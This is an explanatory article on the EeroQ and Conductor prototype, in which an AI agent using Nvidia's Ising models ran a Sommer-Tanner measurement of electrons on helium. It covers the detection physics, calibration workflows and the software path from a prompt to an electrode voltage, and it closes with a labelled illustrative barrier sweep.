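# The EeroQ and Conductor autonomous quantum lab prototype built with Nvidia Ising

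## What was announced in April 2026, and the background to it

The EeroQ and Conductor autonomous quantum lab is a prototype in which an AI agent operates an experiment on a quantum-computing chip. EeroQ, based in Chicago, designs the chip. Conductor Quantum, based in San Francisco, writes AI software for running quantum hardware. On 14 April 2026 the two companies announced that an agent had carried out an experiment on a real EeroQ device after receiving one instruction in plain English. They said it had moved electrons just above the surface of liquid helium and detected them by the faint electrical signal they produce. The set-up used Ising, a family of AI models for quantum computing that the chip maker Nvidia released the same day. EeroQ and Conductor call the result a proof of concept.

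The prototype combined EeroQ's chip, Nvidia Ising and some of Conductor's own AI models, according to the companies' joint press release (EeroQ and Conductor, 2026). Conductor's software toolkit connected Ising to the experiment. After the prompt, the set-up repeated a Sommer-Tanner measurement over a range of settings and recorded each result. This measurement detects electrons on helium by driving them with an alternating voltage on one electrode and measuring the current they induce in another. The agent used that signal to judge whether it had trapped electrons, and it plotted the data as they came in.

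*The autonomous quantum lab*, a Conductor Quantum blog post from the following month, gives a little more detail. The agent moved electrons from one region of the chip to another by changing the voltages on electrodes beneath the helium, and it measured the signal as the electrons moved. Conductor Quantum says this happened with "no researcher at the controls".

The press release describes the aim as moving "single electrons", while the blog post mentions only "electrons". A single electron induces a far smaller current than many electrons do, so the measurement described in the press release is much harder.

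### EeroQ and Conductor

EeroQ, founded in 2017, wants to build a quantum computer from electrons that float just above liquid helium, steered by electrodes underneath. Its founders told the interview series Decode Quantum that they first planned to store information in an electron's motion. In 2022 they switched to its spin, a quantum property that makes the electron behave like a tiny magnet, because information stored in spin survives longer. Around the same time, the company chose CMOS, the standard technology for making computer chips, and raised about $15 million from the investor B Capital.

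CMOS is attractive because existing factories can make the chips. According to The Quantum Insider's *EeroQ Shows New Approach to Reducing Wiring in Quantum Computing Hardware*, the US commercial foundry SkyWater manufactured an EeroQ chip named Wonder Lake, on which electrons can travel millimetres between zones. It is unclear whether the agent worked on a Wonder Lake chip, since EeroQ and Conductor mention only "an EeroQ test chip".

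Conductor Quantum has two founders. Brandon Severin wrote an Oxford doctorate on AI for silicon quantum devices, and Joel Pendleton built software for tuning superconducting ones. In a post introducing the company, Conductor Quantum (2024) describes how its founders lost weeks to adjusting settings by hand just to get a device working. Its main earlier demonstration involved quantum dots, tiny regions of semiconductor that can trap single electrons. *Parallel measurement workflows in quantum and cryogenic experiments*, an article by Quantum Machines, whose instruments Conductor used, describes software that tuned 128 pairs of dots across 64 devices in one run. Tuning a helium chip is a similar task, because on both kinds of chip someone has to find the electrode voltages that put electrons where they are wanted.

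Conductor also sells Coda, an AI agent that turns plain-language requests into programs for quantum computers. Y Combinator's launch notice, *Coda*, listed connecting the agent to Conductor's lower-level software for controlling and tuning devices as a next step. The EeroQ experiment looks like a move toward that connection, although neither company has said whether Coda ran it.

### Qubits and calibration

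An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits. A qubit is a physical object with two states, labelled 0 and 1, that can also be in a combination of the two. Physicists write the combination as

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1,

where a and b are complex numbers. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². A quantum program is a sequence of operations that change a and b (and link qubits to each other) before the final measurement.

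Many kinds of object can serve as a qubit. One Quantinuum machine uses 98 atoms suspended by electric fields, as Vicinanza (2026) describes for general readers in *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal*. In EeroQ's design, the qubit's two states would be the two directions of an electron's spin.

Qubits are easy to disturb. The best quantum processors make an error about once in every thousand operations, and Nvidia says in a technical post that scientific and commercial uses require a rate of one in a trillion or better. Part of the gap is due to the processors' settings. Calibration, which means measuring a quantum device and adjusting its settings until it works as intended, takes a long time.

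An engineer can flip a superconducting qubit from 0 to 1 with a microwave pulse of the right strength and frequency. To find the strength, the engineer tries a range of values, measures the qubit many times at each one, and plots how often the result is 1. The points rise and fall like a wave, and the first peak marks the strength that flips the qubit. Software normally finds the peak by fitting a curve to the points. The frequency comes from a separate, earlier experiment. If the qubit's frequency has drifted since then, the engineer has to find it again and then repeat the strength experiment.

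*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces a test for AI models that read such plots, reports that each qubit needs dozens of these experiments and that the result of one can invalidate another. It adds that the settings drift as the surroundings and hardware change, so the work is never finished. Conductor Quantum estimates that the work takes an afternoon for one small device and several weeks for ten, and that it can't be done by hand at 1,000 qubits. The company gives no data for these figures and sells a product meant to solve the problem. But Cao and colleagues, most of whom work elsewhere, also describe a workload that grows much faster than the number of qubits.

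The April experiment belongs to an earlier stage than the pulse example. An electron has to be in a known place before anyone can use its spin as a qubit, and neither company reports that the agent performed any operation on a qubit. In 2024, Conductor Quantum likewise described finding the voltages that isolate electrons in semiconductor chips as "just step one", with readout, pulses and operations still to tune.

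### Agents, and models that read plots

Software already does a good deal of calibration, mostly by following a fixed workflow of running a measurement, checking the result and going on to the next. An agent is a program in which a language model calls software tools and chooses each next step based on the results, so nobody has to write down every branch in advance.

Conductor Quantum acknowledges that this freedom has drawbacks. It recommends starting with fixed routines because they are fast and predictable, and because an engineer can see exactly where one failed. It argues that agents could help when a routine fails. A fixed routine cannot distinguish a bad calibration step from a broken device, and it does not consider whether the refrigerator is wired incorrectly. An agent supervising the routines could, in principle, compare the failure with past runs and propose a different order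 of steps. This is an argument about what agents should be good at, and the EeroQ announcement contains no example of an agent diagnosing a fault.

Agents built on language models had already run experiments on superconducting qubits in a study published in the journal *Patterns* in September 2025. Shuxiang Cao, of Nvidia and Oxford, and Zijian Zhang, of the University of Toronto, led the study. The University of Oxford described a closed loop in which the system could repeat an experiment or adapt it based on the result. After each experiment, the agent has to work out what happened. The study exposed this problem, and *QCalEval*, which lists Cao and Zhang as its first two authors, takes it up.

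In a physics laboratory, results usually appear as a plot. A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can report, for example, that a plot shows no signal or that the range of settings was too narrow. Cao and colleagues call such models the "eyes" of calibration agents. In each turn of the loop, the agent picks settings and sends them to the instruments. The instruments return numbers, which software plots. The vision-language model describes the plot in words, and the agent uses the description to choose the next settings or to stop.

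Cao and colleagues give two reasons for having a model read plots when the computer already has the numbers. First, every kind of quantum device produces data that people look at as plots, so a single model could serve many laboratories without special connections to each one's software. Second, curve fitting, the usual method, assumes a formula, and if the formula is wrong for the data, the fit can still return a meaningless number without warning. A model that has been shown many kinds of failure might flag the plot as odd. They propose using the model in addition to curve fitting.

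### Nvidia's Ising models

Nvidia (2026) launched Ising as a family of open models, which anyone can download, run locally and adapt. Its two parts do unrelated jobs.

Ising Decoding is for quantum error correction, which spreads the information of one qubit across many physical ones and repeatedly checks them for signs of errors. A decoder is a non-quantum program that works out from those signs which errors probably occurred, and it has to keep up as new errors arrive. Nvidia's decoders are small neural networks that correct the simpler errors and pass the rest to a conventional program. The company advertises them as up to 2.5 times faster and 3 times more accurate than the standard open-source decoder. According to its technical post, the two figures come from different versions, one built for speed and the other for accuracy, tested under different conditions.

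None of that is relevant to the EeroQ experiment. The agent was looking for electrons, and the chip was not running an error-correcting code, so there was nothing to decode.

Nvidia names both EeroQ and Conductor as users of Ising Calibration, a vision-language model for interpreting plots from quantum experiments, but neither as a user of Ising Decoding. Version 1 of Calibration has 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and is based on Qwen3.5, a general-purpose open model. It averaged 74.7 out of 100 on the *QCalEval* test when given no worked examples. Nvidia says the model's training data drew on information from partners working with several kinds of qubit, including electrons on helium. Nvidia does not say who supplied the electrons-on-helium information, but EeroQ is the only maker of such chips on the company's list of users.

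Two EeroQ employees and three from Conductor, including Severin, also co-wrote *QCalEval* with Sam Stanwyck, Nvidia's director of quantum product. So the April experiment was a joint showcase by organisations that had helped build and test the model, rather than a trial by an outside customer.

Ising's contribution is hard to judge because EeroQ and Conductor credit both Ising and Conductor's own models without saying what each did. They also do not identify the language model that chose the agent's actions.

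### What the companies claimed, and what they published

The executives' statements in the press release are mostly about the future. Nick Farina, EeroQ's co-founder and chief executive, called AI one of the most powerful tools for building a large quantum computer and predicted that development time "will be greatly accelerated". Severin, Conductor's chief executive, expects the field's biggest advances to come from "machine intelligence working independently", faster and on a larger scale than anyone has seen, and called the lab an early signal of this. Stanwyck said the work "shows how transformative AI can be to develop and run quantum hardware".

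Only Stanwyck's claim is about what the demonstration has already established, and no measurement supports it. EeroQ and Conductor do not report how long the agent took, how long a person would have needed, the wording of the prompt, the number of measurements, or how often the agent misread its data. Conductor Quantum's blog post also omits these details, although it ranks the demonstration as "autonomous", the highest of the company's three levels of laboratory automation. The experiment probably ran, since two named companies described it in public and the task is plausible for current agents, but the published accounts do not show how well it ran.

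The index of Conductor Quantum's blog dates the post to 9 May, three and a half weeks after the announcement, although the post opens as though the news had just broken. It links to the two press releases and to *QCalEval*, the nearest thing to a scientific paper on the subject. But the main text of *QCalEval* is about scoring models on a fixed set of plots and does not mention the EeroQ run.

No paper, dataset, video or case study on the run appears to have been published by December 2026. Conductor's next post, *Coda Node* (28 May), was about connecting laboratories' own quantum processors to its agent and does not mention EeroQ. As of August, Nvidia's *Ising* index of developer posts listed only the launch post and a 27 July post on version 1.5 of Ising Calibration. The July post again lists electrons on helium among the sources of training data but does not mention the April experiment.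 Version 1.5 could not have been used in that experiment because it was released more than three months later.

EeroQ has published peer-reviewed papers on its hardware. In October 2025, EeroQ (2025) announced a paper in *Physical Review X* on detecting and controlling single trapped electrons at temperatures above 1 kelvin, more than a hundred times warmer than in earlier experiments. In June 2026, EeroQ (2026) announced another, in *Nature Physics*, on strongly coupling a microwave photon to an electron on helium.

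## How electrons on helium are detected

The agent looked for electrons with a measurement that physicists have used since 1971. EeroQ's hardware papers describe this measurement in far more detail than the announcement does.

### Why an electron floats above helium

An electron near liquid helium slightly displaces the charges inside the helium atoms, and the displaced charges attract the electron in return. Physicists calculate this attraction by imagining a small positive charge, called the image charge, as far below the surface as the electron is above it. Helium responds only weakly to electric fields, so the image charge is about 2.7% of the electron's own. At height z the attraction gives the electron an energy of

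V(z) = −[(ε − 1)/(ε + 1)] × e²/(16πε₀z),

where e is the electron's charge and ε₀ is a constant of nature. The number ε describes how strongly a material responds to an electric field. It is 1 for empty space and 1.056 for liquid helium.

This attraction doesn't pull the electron into the liquid because every helium atom already has a full shell of electrons, and the Pauli exclusion principle, a rule of quantum mechanics, stops another electron from sharing their states. Entering the liquid would take 1.1 electronvolts, according to *Quantum Electronics on Quantum Liquids and Solids* (Guo, Konstantinov and Jin, 2024). The attraction binds the electron to the surface with less than a thousandth of that energy, so the electron stays outside, on average about 11 nanometres above the surface. At around 1 kelvin, it has too little energy to reach the next energy level for vertical motion, but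 it can still move sideways.

Electrons on helium are appealing as qubits because there is little nearby to disturb them. Semiconductors contain defects, trapped charges and often magnetic nuclei, all of which can upset an electron's spin. The helium surface has none of these, and an electron there is disturbed mainly by helium vapour and tiny ripples. Theorists therefore expect the spin to hold its quantum state for a long time. *Strong coupling of a microwave photon to an electron on helium* (Koolstra, Glen and colleagues, 2025) cites a prediction of more than 10 seconds, while *Image-charge detection of electrons on helium in an on-chip trapping device* (Belianchikov, Morais and Konstantinov, 2025) cites a prediction of more than 100 seconds.

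### Loading the chip

The agent's chip remains unnamed, but EeroQ's paper *Selective Shuttling of Electrons on Helium Using a CMOS Control Platform* (Castoria, Byeon and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of electron detection on the Wonder Lake chip. The paper later appeared in *Physical Review Applied*, according to the trade publication Quantum Computing Report.

The EeroQ team first cooled the Wonder Lake chip to about 1.2 kelvin in a sealed copper box. Below 2.17 kelvin, helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction. Helium gas enters the box through a thin steel tube and condenses, and a film about 30 nanometres thick spreads over the whole chip. Capillary action then fills the microchannels, which are trenches 2.5 micrometres wide and 1.8 micrometres deep.

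The amount of helium matters, and an operator can check it before adding electrons. Belianchikov and colleagues did this by connecting their chip to a circuit with a natural frequency of about 1 megahertz. Helium between the electrodes lowers that frequency. As they added helium, the frequency dropped suddenly when the channels filled and again when the liquid covered the entire device. The useful helium level lies between those two points.

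Next, a heated tungsten filament above the chip gives off electrons, some of which land on the helium. Wonder Lake holds them there with about +5 volts on electrodes at the bottom of the channels and −6 volts on the metal around the channels. The chip's storage area, the Reservoir, holds roughly 3 million electrons.

To isolate a few electrons, the team raises a set of "Door" electrodes to +2 volts, which lets electrons spill from the Reservoir into a transport channel. Setting the Doors back to −5 volts traps a small packet of electrons on the far side. The team then moves the packet by changing the voltages on the channel's electrodes in a repeating three-part pattern, much as some camera chips move charge. Castoria and colleagues repeated such steps more than a billion times without detecting any loss of electrons.

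Conductor Quantum's account of the agent's work does not mention the refrigerator, the helium supply or the filament, so people probably prepared the chip before the agent started.

### Driving electrons and sensing them

A wire cannot touch electrons floating in a vacuum without removing them. In 1971, the physicists W. T. Sommer and D. J. Tanner measured how easily electrons move across helium by driving and sensing them through electrodes that never touched them. At about 1 kelvin, they measured a mobility on the order of a million square centimetres per volt-second, as Guo and colleagues report. An electron with that mobility drifts at 100 metres per second in a field of one volt per metre.

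Wonder Lake uses the same idea on a much smaller scale. Each of its sensors has a Drive electrode and a Sense electrode, with a narrow Barrier electrode between them and a Confinement electrode at each end. An alternating voltage on the Drive electrode pushes the packet back and forth. The induced current is the flow of charge as electrons arriving above the Sense electrode attract positive charge into the metal, then release it when they leave.

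A simple circuit describes the measurement on larger groups of electrons. The driven electrode and the electrons above it act as a capacitor, and so do the electrons and the sensing electrode. Between the two capacitors lies the resistance of the electrons themselves. If both capacitors have capacitance C and the electrons have resistance R, a driving voltage V at frequency f produces a current of

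I = ωCV / √(4 + (ωRC)²), where ω = 2πf.

Zou, Konstantinov and Rees (2021), in *On dynamical ordering in a 2D electron crystal*, fitted this circuit to a channel 100 micrometres long. They found a capacitance of 0.6 picofarads and resistances from 0.7 to 5.9 megohms as they varied the temperature. At their frequency of 20 kilohertz, the two capacitors impede the current about as much as a 27-megohm resistor would, so even the highest measured resistance reduces the current by only about 2%. It does noticeably shift the current's timing relative to the drive. The current collapses only when the resistance rises well beyond tens of megohms, as happens when the channel is almost empty. The current can therefore stay nearly level over much of a sweep and then fall abruptly.

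On Wonder Lake, the packets are so small and respond so quickly that Castoria and colleagues ignore the resistance. They treat the signal as a count of the electrons that move on and off the Sense electrode in each cycle.

A lock-in amplifier extracts this signal from the noise. It multiplies the incoming voltage by a reference wave at the drive frequency and averages the product, so signals at other frequencies average towards zero. It outputs two components, one in step with the drive and one a quarter-cycle out of step, which together give the size and timing of the current.

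Filtering by frequency cannot remove crosstalk, because crosstalk has the same frequency as the signal. The Drive and Sense electrodes form a small capacitor, so some of the driving voltage reaches the Sense electrode even when the chip holds no electrons. With Wonder Lake's 2-volt drive, a direct capacitance of less than a ten-millionth of a picofarad would produce as large a signal as one electron. To cancel crosstalk, Castoria and colleagues send a second wave, nearly opposite in phase, to another electrode. They adjust this wave to minimize the output while the sensor is empty, before loading electrons. Zou and colleagues measured the crosstalk separately and subtracted it from the data.

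### Finding pinch-off

A current that appears after loading suggests that electrons are present. Sweeping the voltage on the Barrier electrode is a stronger test. A negative voltage there repels electrons, so fewer get across as it becomes more negative. At pinch-off none do, and a signal carried by electrons should disappear, whereas crosstalk should change little during the sweep.

Asfaw, Kleinbaum and colleagues (*Transport Measurements of Surface Electrons in 200 nm Deep Helium-Filled Microchannels*, 2018) drove electrons between two reservoirs through one narrow channel at 1.7 kelvin, using 10 millivolts at 260 hertz, while making the barrier more negative. The current stopped at −340 millivolts. At a higher electron density it stopped at −480 millivolts, and at the highest density it stopped at −720 millivolts. The right barrier voltage therefore depends on how many electrons the chip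 is holding, so a value from an earlier loading may be wrong for the next one.

Zou and colleagues give the number of electrons per unit area in the channel as

n = (εε₀/αeh) × (αV₁ + βV₂ − Vₑ).

Here h is the depth of the channel, V₁ is the voltage on the electrode beneath it, and V₂ is the voltage on the electrodes beside it. The weights α and β add up to 1 and describe how much influence each voltage has. Vₑ is the electric potential of the electrons in the reservoirs. Pinch-off comes when the expression in the second bracket reaches zero. On a map with V₁ along one axis and V₂ along the other, the points that satisfy this condition form a straight line, with a current on one side and none on the other. (The *QCalEval* benchmark includes pinch-off plots.)

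On Wonder Lake, Castoria and colleagues swept the Barrier from −9 to −1 volts and the Confinement electrodes from −10 to 0 volts. The signal was large when the Barrier was less negative and the Confinement electrodes squeezed the packet from the sides. At the opposite settings, the electrons stayed on one side of the Barrier and the signal was small.

To find out how many electrons were in each packet, the team calculated where the electrons would sit at both extremes of the driving voltage. They repeated this for different packet sizes and compared the simulated maps with the measured one. The map for 37 electrons matched very well. The simulation also explained why the signal peaks and then weakens as the Barrier becomes more attractive. When the Barrier is too attractive, electrons gather directly above it and move less. An operator seeking a bigger signal can therefore open the barrier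 too far.

### How small the signal from one electron is

Castoria and colleagues next removed electrons from the packets in stages. Each time, the edge of the signal region moved, and simulations with 11, 7, 2 and 1 electrons fitted the four resulting maps. After they tried to remove more, the signal was too small to measure.

The team concludes that each sensor in the last map held a single electron "on average". The measurement cannot show how many electrons each individual sensor held, because it adds up the output of 34 sensors wired in parallel. The average would also be one if some sensors held two electrons and an equal number held none. Clear steps in the signal as the number of electrons fell would have been stronger evidence, but the team saw none.

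The 34 sensors are there because one electron produces so little voltage. When a charge q reaches an electrode with capacitance C, the voltage changes by q/C. The stray capacitance between Wonder Lake's Sense electrode and ground is 19 picofarads, so one electron moving fully on and off the electrode can change the voltage by at most

(1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) / (19 × 10⁻¹² farads) ≈ 8.4 nanovolts.

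With one electron in each of 34 sensors, the voltage changes by about 287 nanovolts. The capacitance is not unusual, since *Image-charge detection of the Rydberg transition of electrons on superfluid helium* (2022) uses the same relation for a different device in which a cable alone contributes about 20 picofarads.

Castoria and colleagues print a formula that also divides by 2π, but the 2π looks like a misprint. They report a signal of about 26 microvolts from packets of 45 electrons. With 34 parallel sensors and their amplifier's gain of 6, the formula gives up to 27 microvolts without the 2π and only about 4 with it. The comparison is approximate because they took that reading with a second amplifier and do not state its exact gain.

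The amplifier has a noise level of about 10 nanovolts per root hertz, which leaves about 10/√(2t) nanovolts of noise after t seconds of simple averaging. An 8.4-nanovolt swing has a root-mean-square value of 3.0 nanovolts, which is the value to compare with the noise. The times below assume that every electron moves fully on and off the Sense electrode, that crosstalk cancels perfectly, that the noise figure refers to the amplifier's input, and that the signal must be five times the noise.

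| Electrons in the measurement | Averaging time per point | Time for a map of 100 × 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 electron in 1 sensor | 140 seconds | 16 days |
| 1 electron in each of 34 sensors | 0.12 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 45 electrons in 1 sensor | 0.07 seconds | 12 minutes |

If the noise figure refers to the amplifier's output, all the times in the table become 36 times shorter. A map of one electron in one sensor would then take about 11 hours. Real electrons couple imperfectly to the electrode, which lengthens these times. Castoria and colleagues expect that thinner helium and less stray capacitance could increase the signal 10 to 100 times. A tenfold increase would cut the averaging time by a factor of 100.

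The press release refers to "single electrons", but the blog post refers only to "electrons". The difference matters because, under the same assumptions, a packet of 45 electrons needs about 2,000 times less averaging than one electron in the same sensor. If the agent was looking for packets of that size, almost any sensible settings would have given it a clear signal. If it isolated one electron in one sensor, it did something the Wonder Lake paper leaves to future devices. Alternatively, it may have repeated the paper's parallel measurement, with an average of one electron in each of many sensors. Neither company gives the number of electrons, the number of sensors or the averaging time, so the public record does not show which of these happened.

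The size of a signal alone is not enough to count electrons. Belianchikov and colleagues used a different detection method, in which radiation lifts electrons to a higher energy state above the helium. They calculated that one fully excited electron would induce a current of 2.9 femtoamperes. The weakest signal they detected was 2.8 femtoamperes, but they estimated that about a hundred electrons had contributed to it, after allowing for incomplete excitation and for electrons spread across the trap.

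EeroQ has firmer evidence of single electrons from another device. In *Sensing and Control of Single Trapped Electrons Above 1 Kelvin*, Castoria, Beysengulov and colleagues (2024) connected an electron trap to a superconducting microwave resonator, a circuit that resonates at a sharply defined frequency. Electrons in the trap lower that frequency. At 1.1 kelvin, the team removed electrons a few at a time and saw the frequency settle at four successive levels, which they matched to four, three, two and one electrons. The last electron shifted the 6-gigahertz frequency by up to 30 kilohertz, or five parts in a million. The team also reported, about a year before the Wonder Lake results, that measurements of induced current on chips of that kind had not yet been sensitive enough to detect single electrons.

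### How the measurement goes wrong

Most failures leave a recognisable mark on a barrier sweep, but several of them look alike.

| Problem | What the sweep looks like |
|---|---|
| No electrons on the helium | A flat line at the background level |
| Every barrier voltage in the sweep is too negative | The same flat line, although electrons are present |
| No barrier voltage in the sweep is negative enough | A signal throughout, with no drop to the background |
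| Electrons escape during the sweep | A drop that does not reverse when the barrier opens again, or an edge that moves between repeats |
| Crosstalk is not cancelled | A signal that remains after pinch-off, or when the sensor is empty |
| Too much noise | Scattered points that hide the edge and settle down with longer averaging |

A flat line at the background level is the hardest to interpret. The filament may have failed, the channels may contain too little helium, the packet may never have reached the sensor, or the barrier may have been closed throughout. To check for the first two problems, the team uses three separate electrodes in Wonder Lake's Reservoir to make another Sommer-Tanner measurement on the millions of electrons stored there. They do this after firing the filament and again during the experiment. If the Reservoir gives a signal and the sensor does not, the fault lies in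 the loading, the barrier setting or the sensor.

A partial loss of electrons is easier to miss because the sweep still has a normal shape. With fewer electrons, pinch-off comes at a less negative voltage, as in the measurements by Asfaw and colleagues. Someone who sees only a sweep taken after the loss has no reason to suspect a problem. Sweeping the voltage both ways, or returning to the same setting later, would reveal the loss.

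The current can also fall for reasons unrelated to the barrier. At low temperature and high density, electrons on helium form a regular pattern called a Wigner crystal, which presses a lattice of dimples into the liquid and drags these dimples along. In *Sliding of Electron Crystal of Finite Size* (2018), Lin, Smorodin and colleagues saw the current rise as they filled a channel, then fall at voltages above about 1 volt, when the crystal formed. A program that checked only for a falling current could misclassify an overfull channel as empty. The helium can move too. *Effect of helium surface fluctuations on the Rydberg transition of trapped electrons* (2025) describes oscillations in the measured signals after pulses of radiation and attributes them to the liquid's level rising and falling in the channel.

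The Sommer-Tanner current can fall to zero while electrons remain in the channel. Belianchikov and colleagues recorded it alongside their more sensitive radiation signal, which persisted after the current had vanished. Their simulations showed that the middle of the channel had emptied, which blocked the current, while some electrons remained near its ends. An agent that relied on the Sommer-Tanner signal alone to check for trapped electrons would have missed them.

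### How far the platform had come by late 2026

EeroQ can move electrons around a chip with few control wires. One part of Wonder Lake has 128 transport channels, each with seven addressable gates. Each gate connects to one of the two control lines for its position, which allows 2⁷ = 128 wiring patterns, and every channel has a different one. By setting the voltages on these 14 lines, the team can move the electron packet in any chosen channel while the others stay where they are. Castoria and colleagues detected a packet from each of the 128 channels in turn. They also loaded 96 sensor positions in sequence without emptying them, and the signal kept growing, which confirmed that the readings came from separate packets.

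Moving an electron is still far from computing with its spin. The main advance towards that goal in 2026 was the strong-coupling result published in *Nature Physics* in June. Koolstra and colleagues trapped one electron in a microwave resonator and measured how strongly its sideways motion interacted with a single photon, the smallest possible amount of microwave energy. The coupling rate was 118 megahertz, higher than the rates at which the resonator lost energy (23 megahertz) and the electron's motion lost its quantum state (61 megahertz in the best conditions). The electron and the photon could therefore exchange energy before these losses occurred. The resonator's single peak split into two, as theory predicts for strong coupling.

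The electron's motion would make a poor qubit at present. It can stay excited for up to 0.76 microseconds, but a loss rate of 61 megahertz means that a quantum combination of its states lasts only about 2.6 nanoseconds. Koolstra and colleagues suspect the cause is either ripples on the helium or stray electrons left over from loading. Electrons on solid neon, a rival system, reach about 93 microseconds, according to the 2024 paper by Castoria and colleagues. But neon's rough surface traps electrons in random places, which makes them harder to position.

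EeroQ wants to use an electron's motion only to read its spin. It plans to put a small magnet beside the trap so that the magnetic field varies with position. The electron's spin would then affect its motion, and the resonator would detect the difference. Researchers have already done this with electrons in semiconductors, and Koolstra and colleagues believe that reading a spin on helium within microseconds is "within reach". *Electrons on Helium and Entangled Quantum Sensors for Particle Physics* (June 2026) still describes spin readout as possible "in principle". *Dispersive Microwave Sensing for Quantum Computing with Floating Electrons* (2026) likewise describes long spin lifetimes on helium as an expectation.

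Quantum Computing Report called the approach "less mature than other, more common modalities" in its coverage of the *Nature Physics* paper. EeroQ's best results also come from three separate devices. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Clear Critical Hurdle For Electron-on-Helium Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that the transport chip worked at about 1.2 kelvin and the single-electron trap at 1.1, but the strong-coupling experiment ran at temperatures as low as 0.007 kelvin. When the team warmed the strong-coupling device to 0.45 kelvin, still colder than the other two, its decoherence rate rose almost tenfold.

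## How an English instruction becomes an experiment on the chip

Several layers of ordinary software turn a language model's text into a voltage on an electrode, and people have to write most of them before an agent can do anything. EeroQ and Conductor have described the prompt and the kind of plots that resulted, but very little about the steps in between. However, Conductor publishes the manual for its laboratory toolkit, and other groups have described similar agents in detail, which makes it possible to reconstruct most of the steps.

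### From the prompt to a routine

EeroQ and Conductor have not released their prompt, but its wording may matter less than the information the agent received with it. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts given to an agent that ran an experiment at Duke University on charged atoms held by electric fields. One prompt was a single sentence asking the agent to develop a laser-cooling experiment, but the operators also supplied a document about the hardware, the alignment and power of the laser, and the approximate size of its beam. A short prompt about the EeroQ chip could likewise have come with pages of notes on electrodes and working voltages.

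The agent then needs a plan. For a Sommer-Tanner measurement, it might check that the chip holds electrons, move some of them to a sensor and sweep the barrier. A language model could work out these steps from general knowledge or follow a procedure written by laboratory staff. Neither company says which happened in April.

Next, the agent chooses a routine, a tested piece of code that performs one measurement. Routines are the basis of Stanza, an open-source toolkit that Conductor wrote while tuning its 128 pairs of quantum dots, according to Conductor Quantum's *Overview*. Conductor's *Announcing Stanza* explains that an engineer writes each routine as a short Python function and lists the electrodes, instruments and default settings in a separate text file. Stanza also includes Conductor's own routines for measuring background noise and checking for leakage.

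The companies do not say whether the agent wrote code for the Sommer-Tanner measurement or selected a ready-made routine and filled in a few numbers. EeroQ had already made this measurement many times on Wonder Lake, so working code for it almost certainly existed before April.

The agent starts a routine with a tool call, a short structured message that gives the routine's name and settings. EeroQ and Conductor say only that Conductor's "quantum AI toolkit" connected Ising to the experiment, which could mean Stanza. Conductor also has an interface through which agents can use Coda, but the company's *Introducing Coda MCP* describes that interface as a way to run quantum programs on simulators and finished quantum computers, and the April experiment had no quantum program to run. Coda may still have been the agent in charge, since Nvidia's launch post lists it with Cursor and Claude Code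 among the coding agents that partners had connected to the calibration workflow.

### From the routine to a voltage

Stanza's text file links each electrode's name to a physical wire. In an example from Conductor Quantum's *Device Configuration*, an electrode called BARRIER is on channel 2 of a voltage source and must stay between −1.5 and 0 volts. The file also sets how fast the voltage may change. When a routine requests −0.8 volts on BARRIER, Stanza checks the limits and passes the request to a driver, code that translates it into commands for a particular instrument. A request outside the limits causes an error before anything reaches the hardware.

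Conductor Quantum's *Quickstart Guide* contains a complete barrier sweep. The sweep raises one electrode from −2 to 0 volts and measures the current for a thousandth of a second at each of 100 points. At the guide's setting of 1 volt per second, this takes about two seconds, nearly all of it spent changing the voltage. Stanza saves the data automatically and can update a plot in a web browser as the points arrive. The "plots of real-time data" in the press release could have come from a feature like this.

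The measurements documented for Stanza send direct current through metal contacts, but EeroQ's Sommer-Tanner measurement uses an alternating voltage and no contacts. Someone therefore had to extend Stanza or connect the agent to EeroQ's existing control software.

The guide's shutdown routine would also need to change. It sets every control voltage to zero, which is a sensible resting state for a semiconductor device. But on a chip like Wonder Lake, those voltages hold the electrons in their channels, so the routine would lose the electrons. Limits on individual voltages would not prevent this, because zero is normally an allowed setting.

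EeroQ and Conductor say the agent controlled the electrode voltages. They do not say whether it could set any voltage or only start routines, or what limits the software imposed.

### From the plot to the next setting

Ising is used after the experiment's results have been plotted. Conductor Quantum's *Agents*, a documentation page now marked as deprecated, shows how a program uses version 1 of Ising Calibration. The program sends an image of the plot and an optional question. The model returns a written assessment of what the experiment shows, whether it succeeded, which values to extract and what to do next. Conductor added this service to its public interface the day after the EeroQ announcement, in an update titled *NVIDIA Ising Calibration agent and QEC Decoding models*.

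Used this way, Ising receives a picture and returns text. It has no connection to the instruments, so another program had to turn that text into the next tool call. That program could have been a general-purpose language model or one of Conductor's own AI models. Conductor had already built models that find pinch-off voltages in measured data, and when it launched Stanza, it planned to send data from routines directly to them. If the prototype used one of those models, Ising's analysis might have added little. The companies say that the signal let the agent determine whether it had trapped electrons, but they don't say which model interpreted the signal.

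It is just as unclear how the set-up chose each new setting. According to the press release, it ran the experiment several times "across different parameters". That could mean it used a list of voltages fixed in advance, or that an agent chose each setting based on the last result. The "autonomous" label suggests the second, because Conductor Quantum expects an agent at that level to interpret its data and iterate.

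Conductor also says that an autonomous laboratory logs every action, measurement and decision. If the April set-up did this, the companies could answer most of these questions from the logs, which they have not released.

### An illustrative barrier sweep

The following run is an illustration, not a record of the April experiment. The Door voltages and the final barrier range come from EeroQ's Wonder Lake paper, and the other details are made up. When it begins, staff have already cooled the chip, added helium and fired the filament, and the agent has a small set of tested routines.

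1. An engineer types: "Check whether the sensor holds electrons, and find the barrier voltage that stops the signal."
2. The agent makes a plan: test the Reservoir, load the sensor, sweep the barrier.
3. It calls the Reservoir routine. The signal is far above the background, so the chip holds electrons.
4. It calls the loading routine, which sets the Doors to +2 volts and then back to −5 volts, and moves the trapped packet to the sensor.
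5. It calls the barrier routine with a range of −3 to −1 volts. The software sets each voltage in turn, waits for the lock-in amplifier to settle and records the output. A plotting program draws the curve.
6. The vision-language model reports a signal at every voltage and no pinch-off. It recommends trying more negative voltages.
7. The agent requests a sweep down to −12 volts. The software returns an error, because the limit for this electrode is −9 volts. The agent repeats the request with −9.
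8. The new curve drops to the background at about −6 volts.
9. The agent sweeps the barrier in the opposite direction. The signal returns at the same voltage, so the packet has probably kept its electrons.
10. The agent moves the packet away and sweeps the barrier again. The line stays at the background level, so crosstalk did not cause the earlier signal.
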